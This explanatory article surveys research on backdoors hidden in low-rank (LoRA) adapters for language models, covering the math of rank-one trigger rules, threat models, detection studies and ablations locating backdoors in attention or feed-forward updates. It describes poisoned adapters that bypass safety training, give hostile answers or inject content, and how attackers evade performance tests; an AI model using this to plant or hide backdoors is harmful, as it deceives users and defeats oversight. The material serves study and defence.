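# Backdoors in low-rank adapters: why they take up little room and why performance tests miss them

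## What a low-rank adapter is and how it can carry a backdoor

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA adapter, is a small set of trained matrices that changes a large language model's behaviour without changing the model's own weights. Developers use adapters to specialise one general model for many tasks, such as classifying support tickets or writing database queries. The files are small and easy to share. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports that public hubs such as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, host hundreds of thousands of community-made adapters, and that many users run one after little more than a quick sanity check.

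A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model. When a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives an output the attacker chose. On other inputs, it behaves almost as it would without the rule. An adapter can carry a backdoor, so attackers can spread backdoors by sharing adapters, as Liu, Liu and colleagues warned in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (2024).

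### The adapted layer

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each customised version is as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, that meant 350 gigabytes per version. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training only small matrices alongside them. In one configuration this cut the stored file to about 35 megabytes, and the method matched or beat full fine-tuning on the three GPT-3 tasks they tried. Earlier work had found that pretrained models can learn a new task even when training can move the weights only within a small random subspace. Hu, Shen and colleagues therefore hypothesised that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix might also need few independent directions.

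Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. At each step the model represents a token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a weight matrix, W₀. LoRA adds a second path beside the first. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, write the adapted layer as

y = W₀h + (α/r)BAh

If h contains d_in numbers and the output y contains d_out, then W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns. The matrix A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d_in or d_out. The second path multiplies h by A, which compresses it to r numbers, and then by B, which expands those to d_out numbers. The layer scales the result by α/r, where α is a constant that the developer sets, and adds it to W₀h. The whole change to the weight matrix, called the low-rank update, is therefore ΔW = (α/r)BA.

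Each row of A measures how far h points in one direction, and the matching column of B determines what the adapter adds to the output in proportion to that measurement. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, writes BA as a sum of r such pairs. A rank-16 update can therefore respond to at most 16 independent directions of its input, even if h contains many thousands of numbers.

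Before training, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards, the user can keep the adapter separate from W₀, or add ΔW to W₀ once and store the sum, in which case the model runs no slower than the base model.

A developer has to choose which matrices receive an update. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. An attention block moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how relevant the other visible tokens are and mixes in their content, weighted by relevance. Its weights are four matrices, the query, key, value and output projections (q, k, v and o). A feed-forward block works on each position separately. It widens the list of numbers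 that represents the position, applies a non-linear function and narrows the list again. In many current models it has three matrices, named gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj. An insertion site is a single attention or feed-forward matrix in one layer with an update attached.

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention projections, for simplicity and to save parameters, and left the feed-forward block to later work. That choice persists in Hugging Face's adapter library, which, according to *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, has preset targets, such as the query and value projections, for common model families. Thinking Machines found that adapting only attention hurts performance. In its tests, adapters on the feed-forward blocks alone did better than adapters on attention alone, even with about the same number of parameters. Lelle's adapters use all seven matrices. Two adapters of equal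 rank may therefore change quite different parts of a model, and a defender who checks only the attention projections may see just a minor part of the update.

### How small an adapter is

At each insertion site, the adapter stores r × d_in numbers for A and r × d_out for B. If a model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and all four attention projections in each layer are square matrices with rank-16 updates, each site needs 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The matrix modified there has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million. Across 4 × 32 = 128 sites, the adapter has 16,777,216 numbers, the same as one of the matrices it modifies. That is roughly 0.25% of a model with 7 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 34 megabytes and the model 14 gigabytes.

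Some adapters are larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines counted about 3 million adapter parameters at rank 1 and 700 million, nearly 9% of the model's size, at rank 256 with every layer adapted. "Low rank" describes the shape of the update at each site, so a developer can still make the adapter as a whole large.

A user who downloads an adapter typically gets two files, a configuration file and a file of weights. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the weights file of an adapter for a 350-million-parameter model is 6.3 megabytes. The configuration names the base model, and the loading software fetches that model and attaches the adapter to it. The same software lets a developer train selected layers in full alongside the adapter, such as the final layer that turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. The rank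 limit does not apply to those layers, so a defender who relies on the update being low-rank has to check whether the adapter includes any.

### Measuring an update and a detector

Comparing a clean adapter with a poisoned one requires a way to describe a matrix in a few numbers, such as its singular values. These are the strengths of the matrix's independent directions, listed from largest to smallest. A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 4 and the second by 3 has singular values 4 and 3. A rank-16 update has at most 16 singular values above zero.

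The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's overall size. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so for the matrix just described it is √(16 + 9) = 5. In GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a norm of 61.95 for a query matrix and 6.91 for its rank-4 update, about a ninth as much. An update that takes up very little storage can therefore still change the matrix noticeably.

Two updates can have the same norm but very different structures. A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 3 has a norm of 5. A matrix that multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 0 has the same norm, but all its strength lies in one direction. Spectral concentration measures this difference. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute it as the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values,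 which gives 4/7, or about 0.57, for the first matrix and 1 for the second.

AUC measures how well a detector works. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two poisoned adapters score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The poisoned adapter scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

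### Backdoors

The idea of a neural network backdoor predates LoRA and comes from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches a required level. An attacker therefore wants the network to pass this test and to misclassify any image that contains the trigger.

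They first tried this with handwritten digits, using a small bright mark in the corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and it gave the attacker's chosen label on more than 99% of triggered images. They then built a detector of American traffic signs that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a sticker on it. With a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor, and 90.3% of the stop signs with stickers were classified as speed-limit signs. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, however, accuracy on clean images fell by almost three percentage points. They concluded from the digit experiment that validation testing alone is "*not* sufficient to detect our attack",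 because the validation set contains only clean images.

Backdoor researchers still report these two quantities. Clean accuracy, also called utility, is performance on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. In Lelle's experiments, adapters sort user prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. The test set has 116 prompts, 60 of them injections. Clean accuracy is the share of the 116 that the adapter labels correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of the 60 injections that it labels harmless when the trigger phrase is placed before them. An adapter trained only on clean data had a clean accuracy of 95.7% and an attack success rate of 1.7%, or one injection in 60.

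That last figure shows why an attack success rate needs a baseline, since a model with no backdoor can also produce the attacker's preferred answer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also ran its own attacks, reports one with a 95–96% success rate on a model with weak safety training, and attributes most of that rate to the weak training. On Qwen-4B-Inst, the same attack lowered the refusal rate from 98–99% to 9–10%, and most of that drop can be attributed to the attack because the model refused almost every time beforehand.

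A backdoor leaves a model's performance on ordinary inputs mostly intact, whereas poisoning without a trigger causes damage that a user can see with a held-out test set. Gu and colleagues contrasted backdoors with an earlier attack on collaborative training, which made a network misclassify one class of input 99% of the time. A validation set would have exposed that attack. People often call poisoning without a trigger "untargeted", but Gu and colleagues also use the word for a backdoor that mostly preserves ordinary performance and whose trigger produces any wrong answer instead of a specific one.

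A backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the adapter and does its harm through the model's output, so a malware scanner can't detect it. Some model files can also carry malicious code in the usual sense. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store weights, can run commands on the user's computer as the file loads. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face's software uses for adapters, stores arrays of numbers and prevents this, but it doesn't protect against backdoors.

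### The attacker and the defender

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what each side can do. In Lelle's threat model, the attacker publishes an adapter for a stated task. They control the training data and procedure, can test the adapter as often as they like before release, and write its public description. They cannot alter the base model, because its weights are public and anyone can verify them with a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. They also have no access to the user's prompts or the software that runs the model, so the trigger has to arrive as ordinary input. This is easy when the adapter screens messages from strangers, because anyone who knows the trigger phrase can include it in a message.

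The defender is the person who downloads the adapter. They have its weights and those of the base model, know what the adapter is supposed to do, and can run it on any input they can think of. They do not have the training data, and they do not know the trigger or what output the attacker wanted.

Other studies make different assumptions about the defender and the attacker. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the defender has the adapter's weights but cannot run the model, because a repository may have thousands of adapters to screen. They also make the generous assumption that the attacker has not adjusted the adapter to evade their detector. Obidov and Guo let the defender run the model and use a small set of ordinary prompts known to be clean. They also have a different goal, which is to reject individual inputs that contain a trigger so that a user can keep using a suspect adapter.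 The detection rates from these studies measure different things, so ranking them by headline accuracy would mean little.

A trusted base model helps the defender because the adapter causes any difference between the adapted model's behaviour and the base model's, and the user can switch the adapter off to compare the two. A difference alone doesn't prove that the adapter has a backdoor, because legitimate adapters are also meant to change the model's behaviour.

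A backdoor can also be in the base model instead of the adapter. In an early test of this kind, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of images with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived. For language models, Obidov and Guo describe a defence called Obliviate, which trains an adapter to suppress a backdoor in the base model. Searching that adapter's weights for traces of the attack would be pointless, because the attack is in the base model. Results for backdoored base models do not necessarily apply to the case considered here, where the base model is sound and the adapter is suspect.

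### The claim at issue

The usual concern about adapters is that their structure lets a backdoor stay small, occupying a few directions within an update that is itself a fraction of a percent of the model. By this reasoning, tests of ordinary performance reveal little about whether an adapter has a backdoor, and utility-based detection, which judges an adapter by its clean accuracy, gives a false sense of safety.

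Backdoors may take up little room, and performance tests may miss them, without the first fact explaining the second. The backdoored networks that Gu and colleagues built passed their validation tests four years before LoRA existed, and no limit on rank had shaped their weights. Lelle suspects that adapters received little attention as a vehicle for backdoors because people assumed their small size would hinder an attacker instead, since so few parameters in such a constrained form would leave little room to work with.

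## How a few directions can hold a trigger rule

The simplest low-rank update has rank one. It responds to one direction in a layer's input and moves the layer's output along one direction, which in theory is enough to hold a trigger rule. The rank-one case also makes it easier to see which steps of the usual argument depend on low rank.

### One direction in, one direction out

A rank-one update has the form

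ΔW = σuvᵀ

where v is a list of d_in numbers, u is a list of d_out numbers, and both have length one. The positive number σ is the update's only non-zero singular value. In a rank-one adapter, A is a single row pointing along v, B is a single column pointing along u, and σ combines their lengths with the scaling factor α/r.

For an input h, the update adds

ΔWh = σ(v·h)u

to the layer's output. The dot product v·h is the component of h along v. It is large when h points strongly in that direction and zero when h is at right angles to it. The output therefore always moves along u, by a distance proportional to that component. An input with no component along v leaves the layer exactly as it would have without the adapter, and an input with a tiny component changes by a tiny amount. If a trigger gives h a large component along v and ordinary text does not, the update works as a switch.

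A rank-r update is a sum of r such terms. It has no effect on an input at right angles to all r of its input directions, so it leaves the site's output unchanged for at least d − r of the d independent input directions. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is at least 4,080 directions.

A typical input is a mixture of all 4,096 directions and rarely lies wholly within the 4,080 that the update doesn't affect. An input pointing in a random direction would have, on average, 16/4,096 of its squared length in the other 16 directions, so its component in those directions would be about a sixteenth as long as the whole input. The update would change the output for nearly every such input, by an amount that depends on the strength of each term.

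### A worked example

Suppose a model classifies messages as prompt injections or harmless, and for one injection the correct label scores 2 points higher than the wrong one. If each unit of movement along u reduces that difference by one point, a movement of more than 2 units flips the decision. Let σ = 2.

| Input | Component along v | Movement along u | Lead of the correct label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
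| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Correct |
| With the trigger | 3 | 6 | −4 | Attacker's label |
| Ordinary, but overlapping with v | 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.4 | Attacker's label, by mistake |

The trigger moves the output 60 times as far as the ordinary input does, because its component along v is 60 times as large. In the last row, ordinary text happens to overlap with the trigger's direction, so the model gives the attacker's label with no trigger present. If this happened to one in fifty ordinary inputs, clean accuracy would fall by two percentage points.

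Whether the rule stays hidden depends on the gap between the triggered input's component and the largest components of ordinary inputs. At σ = 1, the triggered input would move the output by 3 and the overlapping input by 1.2, so only the trigger would flip the decision. If the overlapping input also had a component of 3, no value of σ would separate the two.

This argument shows that a rank-one update can hold a trigger rule when triggered and ordinary inputs are far enough apart, but it is not evidence that trained adapters store backdoors this way.

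### Small by one measure, large by another

The update in the example is small compared with a random 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02. The matrix's Frobenius norm is about 0.02 × 4,096 = 81.9, and the update's is 2, or 2.4% of that. Adding the update changes almost all of the matrix's 16.8 million entries, but typically by only about 0.0005.

The update is much larger relative to the original matrix when measured by largest singular value. For a random matrix of this kind, that value is about 2 × 0.02 × √4,096 = 2.56, and the update's is 2, or 78% of that. The random matrix spreads its strength over 4,096 directions, while the update puts all its strength into one. A defender who compared only overall norms would see a minor adjustment, even though the update's effect on an input along v is nearly as large as the original matrix's largest effect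 on any input of the same size.

The 78% comes from the numbers chosen for the example, and real adapters can be quite different. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) compared adapters with the pretrained weights of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and found that the update's largest singular value was far below that of the original matrix across layers. They had trained these adapters on clean data to try to remove a backdoor from the base model rather than add one.

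An update can be much smaller than the weights it modifies and still outweigh them in the directions it changes. The rank-4 update that Hu and colleagues measured in GPT-3 had about a ninth of the norm of the query matrix it modified. But when they projected the original weights onto the update's four directions, the norm was 0.32, less than a twentieth of the update's own. They concluded that the adapter strengthens features that the base model already has but does not emphasise.

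### Four meanings of "compact"

People may call a backdoor compact because it takes few parameters, few directions, few insertion sites or few poisoned training examples. A backdoor can have some of these properties but not others.

The number of parameters determines the size of the file, and a backdoor can need very few of them even without a low-rank adapter. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an attack called TrojFM that changed only the trigger tokens' entries in the table that turns tokens into numbers. Its success rate on Llama-3-8B was between 93.5% and 98.3%.

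An adapter's rank is the number of directions it has at each site, so a low-rank adapter can still have many directions across the whole model. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes an adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that has 448 components, each of rank one, so it can respond to 448 directions at every token.

An adapter can also have a high rank limit but modify only one site. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on a single feed-forward matrix of Google's Gemma 3 12B. They recorded what the adapter added to the matrix's output at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage. On the tasks they plotted, almost all of these additions lay along the same line, so the adapter was using one output direction where the limit allowed 64. They did not plot the one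 task that involved a backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples in the training data does not limit the size or rank of the resulting weight change. An attacker may also use too few for the trigger to work reliably. *LLM Forensics* (2026) mentions early tests in which planted triggers were unreliable, and suggests the very small number of trigger examples as a plausible reason.

### What a change to attention can do

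In the worked example, the update changes a score directly. In a transformer, its effect depends on which matrix it modifies. Of the four attention projections, the query and key projections determine which tokens each position attends to, and the value and output projections determine what information is passed on from those tokens. Researchers call these pairs the query-key and output-value circuits, terms that Khilar credits to Elhage and colleagues.

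For each token, the query projection produces a query and the key projection produces a key. The model scores how relevant token j is to token i by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key and dividing by a constant. A rank-one change to the key projection adds σ(v·h_j)u to the key of token j. If that token carries the trigger feature, its key moves far along u, so every later token whose query points along u gives it a higher score.

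The next step magnifies the difference, because the model turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a token attends to 100 tokens with equal scores, each gets 1% of its attention. Raising one token's score by 0.1 increases its share to 1.1%, while raising it by 6 increases its share to about 80%. A rule in the query or key projection could therefore make the model give the trigger most of its attention, and the information already at that position would then dominate the result.

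A rule in the value or output projection could work without changing the attention weights. A rank-one change to the value projection adds σ(v·h_j)u to the content that token j passes on, so the trigger's position would send an extra signal towards the attacker's answer. That signal is multiplied by the attention weight on the trigger's position, so at a weight of 1%, a signal of size 6 shrinks to 0.06. The output projection acts after the model has mixed the content from all positions, so a rule there would have to recognise the trigger in the mixture.

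A trigger rule can similarly be stored in different parts of a feed-forward block. The gate and up projections determine which internal units respond to an input, and the down projection determines what those units add to the output. Since a trigger rule is mathematically possible in any of the seven matrices, only measurements on trained adapters can show where backdoors are actually stored.

### A rank-one edit in a real model

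Research on editing facts comes close to testing the rank-one idea in a working language model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that replaces one fact with another, usually false, by making a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix. The input direction responds to the subject of the fact, such as the Space Needle, and the output direction leads the model to a new answer, such as Paris. ROME calculates the input direction so that the edit changes the layer's response to a sample of Wikipedia text as little as possible.

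They tested it on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 7,500 false facts. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. They also tested neighbouring subjects for which the original answer was still true. The edited model gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of these cases, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model.

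A rank-one update at a single site can attach a new response to one kind of input in a real, non-linear model, with a small but measurable effect on similar inputs. A fact edit differs from a backdoor in that its trigger is the subject's name, so anyone who asks about the subject sees the change. Meng and colleagues also calculated their update from a formula, whereas an attacker who trains an adapter on poisoned data gets whatever solution training finds.

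### The argument and its weak points

The case for linking low rank to hidden backdoors rests on four premises:

1. At each insertion site, a low-rank update leaves most input directions unchanged.
2. The trigger produces a feature that is nearly separate from those of ordinary inputs.
3. The adapter's legitimate task and the backdoor rule both fit within rank r.
4. Performance tests use ordinary inputs.

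If all four claims are true, an adapter can perform its intended task, pass its tests and still carry a backdoor. But each claim needs qualification, and not all of them depend on low rank.

#### Unchanged directions

By definition, a rank-16 update leaves at least 4,080 of 4,096 input directions unchanged, but a hidden rule does not need this property. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to each entry of the update from the worked example gives it full rank, so it leaves no input direction exactly unchanged. The update still holds the same rule, because for an input of length 64 the noise typically moves the output along u by about 0.006, which is negligible beside a margin of 2.

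Results from fully fine-tuned language models support this, as did those from early backdoored image networks. Khilar trained small models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, and planted triggers that made them agree with the user instead. The training had no rank limit, although it left the token table fixed. Working backdoors succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 88%. The experiments come from one independent researcher, use a synthetic task and provide little evidence about models much above a billion parameters.

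If every token's input has zero component along the update's input directions at every adapted site, the adapted model gives exactly the same output as the base model, however non-linear it is. Real inputs usually have small components along those directions, so the outputs are not guaranteed to match, and later layers can shrink or enlarge the small changes that result. Later layers can also make the trigger rule more selective. A gated feed-forward block multiplies two responses to the same input, so if both depend on the trigger feature, a 60-fold difference between triggered and ordinary inputs can grow to several thousand-fold.

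In one case, the update did not need to detect the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a single fixed vector, instead of an adapter, to make Gemma choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added this vector to the model's internal state at the last position of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts of the kind used in training, the model followed the rule almost perfectly.

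They propose that the vector changes the last token's queries to match keys at the trigger's position, and that the content there already points towards risky behaviour. When they restored the base model's queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary. It suggests that the base model's own attention can supply the "if" part of a rule. If so, a search for an update that responds selectively to the trigger would miss the rule.

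Even updates designed to leave ordinary inputs unaffected have limits. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, restricts each edit to directions that a sample of existing knowledge does not use, so in theory the edit cannot alter the layer's response to that sample. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) applied 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. The score on neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, close to the figure originally reported for the method. With further edits, performance held up to about 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. A backdoor may need far fewer changes, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that protecting a sample of inputs at one stage of a model does not protect everything the model does.

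#### A nearly separate feature

The worked example assumes that ordinary inputs have a component of about 0.05 along v, but high dimensionality alone does not make the component that small. If the entries of a 4,096-number input have a typical size of one, the input has a length of about 64. If it pointed in a random direction, its component along v would typically be about 1, and about 16% of such inputs would exceed 1, the point at which the decision in the example flips. For the rule to stay hidden, ordinary text must have a much smaller component along v than random inputs would, or the trigger must produce a component much larger than 3.

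Theory on linear classifiers makes the condition precise. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the ordinary data, that a class of models can memorise while still classifying the ordinary data correctly. If the ordinary data occupy only s of d dimensions and a linear classifier separates them with a clear margin, the capacity is at least d − s. For example, if ordinary inputs filled 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions, there would be room for at least 1,096 added rules. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the consequence that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for the attacker's possible triggers is above zero, and that no attack can succeed under the theorem's conditions if it is zero. The 2021 paper also gives an example of linear classifiers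 with a capacity of zero.

The quantity d − s resembles the d − r from the rank-one derivation, but s measures how much of the space ordinary data occupy, while r measures how much of it the update can respond to. The update's rank does not appear in the theorem. In the theorem, a backdoor is possible because ordinary data leave part of the space unused, which would also be true under full fine-tuning.

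Language models are much less tidy than this theory. The best-studied example is Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the 8-billion-parameter version switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect by running the model on a corrupted version of the phrase, restoring one component at a time to its state under the original phrase, and measuring how much of the shift to French came back.

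In the early layers, attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, combined the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten accounted for 20–25%. In the middle layers, simple classifiers trained to recognise French classified the signal as English. The last feed-forward block then converted the signal into a preference for French words and accounted for about 63% of the effect.

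Some of this supports a separate feature, since the signal seems to travel apart from the model's ordinary representation of French. But Kulumba and colleagues caution that the French direction is poorly defined in those layers, so it is hard to say what the signal is separate from. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined Gaperon models at three sizes and found that some of the heads that assemble the trigger signal also process natural language. Gaperon's developers planted these triggers in pretraining, so an adapter may use a different mechanism, but the findings show that a working trigger can rely on many shared parts.

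Triggers can also be imprecise. Gaperon switched to French at least 96% of the time when the three Latin words appeared in any order except a complete reversal, and 69.8% of the time when they were completely reversed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, words other than the planted trigger also set off the behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. We would expect this from the last row of the worked example, because an update responds to a direction, and more than one phrase can have a large component along that direction. This helps defenders, because a search can succeed without finding the exact phrase.

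#### Room for the task and the rule

If the legitimate task needs a rank-15 update and the backdoor needs a rank-1 update, their sum has rank at most 16, so both fit in a rank-16 adapter. This assumes that each needs only a few directions.

A low rank seems to be enough for many tasks. When Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value projections of GPT-3 to write database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.8% at rank 8, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The choice of projections mattered more than the rank, since adapting only the query projection at rank 1 gave 68.8%. The rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-32B recovered most of the improvement in reasoning that full fine-tuning achieved, mainly through its feed-forward components. However, Hu and colleagues expected a low rank to fail on some tasks, such as adapting a model to a language it had not learned.

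An adapter on a single matrix can be enough for some behaviours. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) compares a rank-one adapter on one layer's down_proj matrix with a rank-32 adapter on every matrix in every layer. With the best layer chosen for each task, the small adapter did as well as the large one on making risky economic choices and writing insecure code. On two versions of a more complex conversational task, the small adapter scored 0.66 and 0.56, while the large one scored 0.72 and 0.68. These comparisons don't measure how much room a backdoor needs alongside a legitimate task.

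The task and the trigger rule may also not occupy separate directions. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that above rank one, many different pairs of matrices produce the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix M, the adapters (B, A) and (BM⁻¹, MA) have the same product and behave identically, although their rows and columns can differ. A defender therefore cannot identify a particular row of A as the backdoor from the factorisation alone. At rank one, the direction is fixed apart from its scale and sign, but it has to carry everything the adapter has learned, and its activity reflects a mixture of meanings.

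The rank limit directly hinders the attacker because a low-rank update may not have room for both the task and the trigger rule, whereas an update with no rank limit always does. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a simplified mathematical model of training to argue that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does, and they report experiments that support this.

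#### Tests on ordinary inputs

The last premise is about the test set, not the shape of the update. How well it supports the argument depends on how "ordinary" the test inputs are, as an example from fact editing shows. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with conventional fine-tuning of one layer. The fine-tuned GPT-2 XL answered 23.2% of questions about unrelated facts correctly, close to the unedited model's 24.2%, which suggested little damage. On a second dataset, which asked about subjects close to the edited ones, the fine-tuned model preferred the right answer in only 40.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing.

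Meng and colleagues could find that damage because they knew which fact they had changed and could choose questions closely related to it. A user who downloads an adapter does not know the trigger, and so does not know which inputs to test.

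## Where in the adapter the backdoor sits

Attention seems like the obvious place for a trigger rule, since a small change there can make a model focus on the trigger. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that 1,299 of the 1,836 LoRA adapters shared on Hugging Face for Llama-2-7B modified only attention's query and value projections. For the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, 558 of 796 modified all four attention projections and the feed-forward block.

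Researchers test whether attention updates are enough for a backdoor by training adapters that modify only attention. To find where the backdoor ends up when training can change every projection, they train the whole adapter and then disable parts of it. These are separate questions, and the two kinds of experiment produce different results.

### Attention updates are enough

Liu and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of commonsense questions and poisoned examples, and varied which projections the adapter could change. They tested three backdoors, which made the model ignore its safety training, give hostile answers, or refuse harmless requests. The average attack success rate across the three was 100% for adapters on the query and value projections, 99.8% for query and key, and 99.5% for all four attention projections. Adding the feed-forward block did not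 improve the attack, which then succeeded 99.2% of the time.

The query-key adapters are the most surprising, because they change how much each position attends to the others but not how the model processes the information it collects. The hostile answers and refusals must therefore have come from abilities the base model already had. This fits the preliminary finding in Gemma that redirecting the last token's queries can be enough to make a model follow a trigger rule. A behaviour that the base model could not produce might need more than a change in attention.

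Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues confined their adapters much further, training rank-16 updates on only the four attention projections of the 21st layer. They could tell poisoned adapters from clean ones by their weights, so the poisoned training data left a detectable trace in attention. But they do not report how often the trigger worked, so it remains unclear whether four matrices in one layer can hold a working backdoor.

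They do have some evidence that these adapters learned the attacker's output, a form of the word "HACK". In Llama-3.2-3B, they took the strongest output direction of the adapter's update to the output projection and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. No form of the word appeared in the lists for clean adapters. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the highest-ranked form was about fifth on average, and at 3% it was about tenth. At 1%, the word was usually absent. However, an adapter that favoured the word on every input would produce the same ranking, so this doesn't show that the trigger controls the output.

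### Deleting parts of a trained adapter

In a 2024 paper, later heavily revised as *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-2-7B to solve mathematics problems and gave each adapter one of two backdoors. One inserted "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI. The other made answers about Joe Biden negative, and GPT-3.5 scored how positive those answers were from 0 to 100. They then deleted one part of the adapter at a time, kept the rest and measured the backdoor again.

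| Part deleted | Answers containing "Amazon" | Positivity of answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Query | 95% | 32.6 |
| Key | 90% | 29.7 |
| Value | 75% | 63.3 |
| Output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35% | 68.7 |
| *Clean adapter, for comparison* | 0% | 76.2 |

Deleting the feed-forward updates weakened both backdoors the most, while the score on a mathematics benchmark stayed at about 0.30. For content injection, deleting the update to any attention projection had a much smaller effect. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a test of about 40 questions, so the apparent gain from deleting the query update may come from a single answer.

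The Biden backdoor is harder to trace to one part of the adapter. It lowered positivity by 44.4 points. Deleting the feed-forward updates reversed 83% of that drop, deleting the value update reversed 71%, and deleting the output update reversed 61%. These figures add up to 215%, which would be impossible if each part held a separate share of the backdoor. The three parts seem to have worked together, so that deleting any one of them removed most of the effect.

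The comparison is also uneven. Llama-2-7B has three feed-forward matrices per layer, each larger than any of the attention matrices. If the adapter modified all three, its feed-forward updates contained about 5.5 times as many numbers as the update to any single attention projection of equal rank. A fairer test would delete all four attention updates at once.

In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues ran that test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the backdoor that produced hostile answers, trying all 30 ways of deleting between one and four of the five parts. The attack success rate was 100% in the 15 cases that kept the feed-forward updates, even when those updates were all that remained, and 0% in the 15 that deleted them. Size cannot easily explain this all-or-nothing result, although the feed-forward updates would contain about twice as many numbers as the four attention updates together.

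They conclude that the backdoor resides mainly in the feed-forward updates, yet the backdoor worked almost every time in their own attention-only adapters. The likely explanation is that training changes the weights very little once the model gives the desired outputs. If the feed-forward updates learn the rule quickly, the attention updates have little left to correct and never learn it. Deleting part of a trained adapter therefore shows what that adapter depends on, but reveals little about what the other parts could have learned if trained without it.

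If so, the location should also depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues relied on this in some of their adapters, making the feed-forward updates learn faster than the attention updates to concentrate the backdoor in the feed-forward part. A defender therefore cannot assume that every attacker's backdoor will be in the same place.

Even a backdoor whose updates are all in the feed-forward block relies on the base model's attention. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so it cannot carry information from the trigger to the position where the model writes its answer. Attention heads played a similar role in Gaperon, where they gathered the trigger's tokens.

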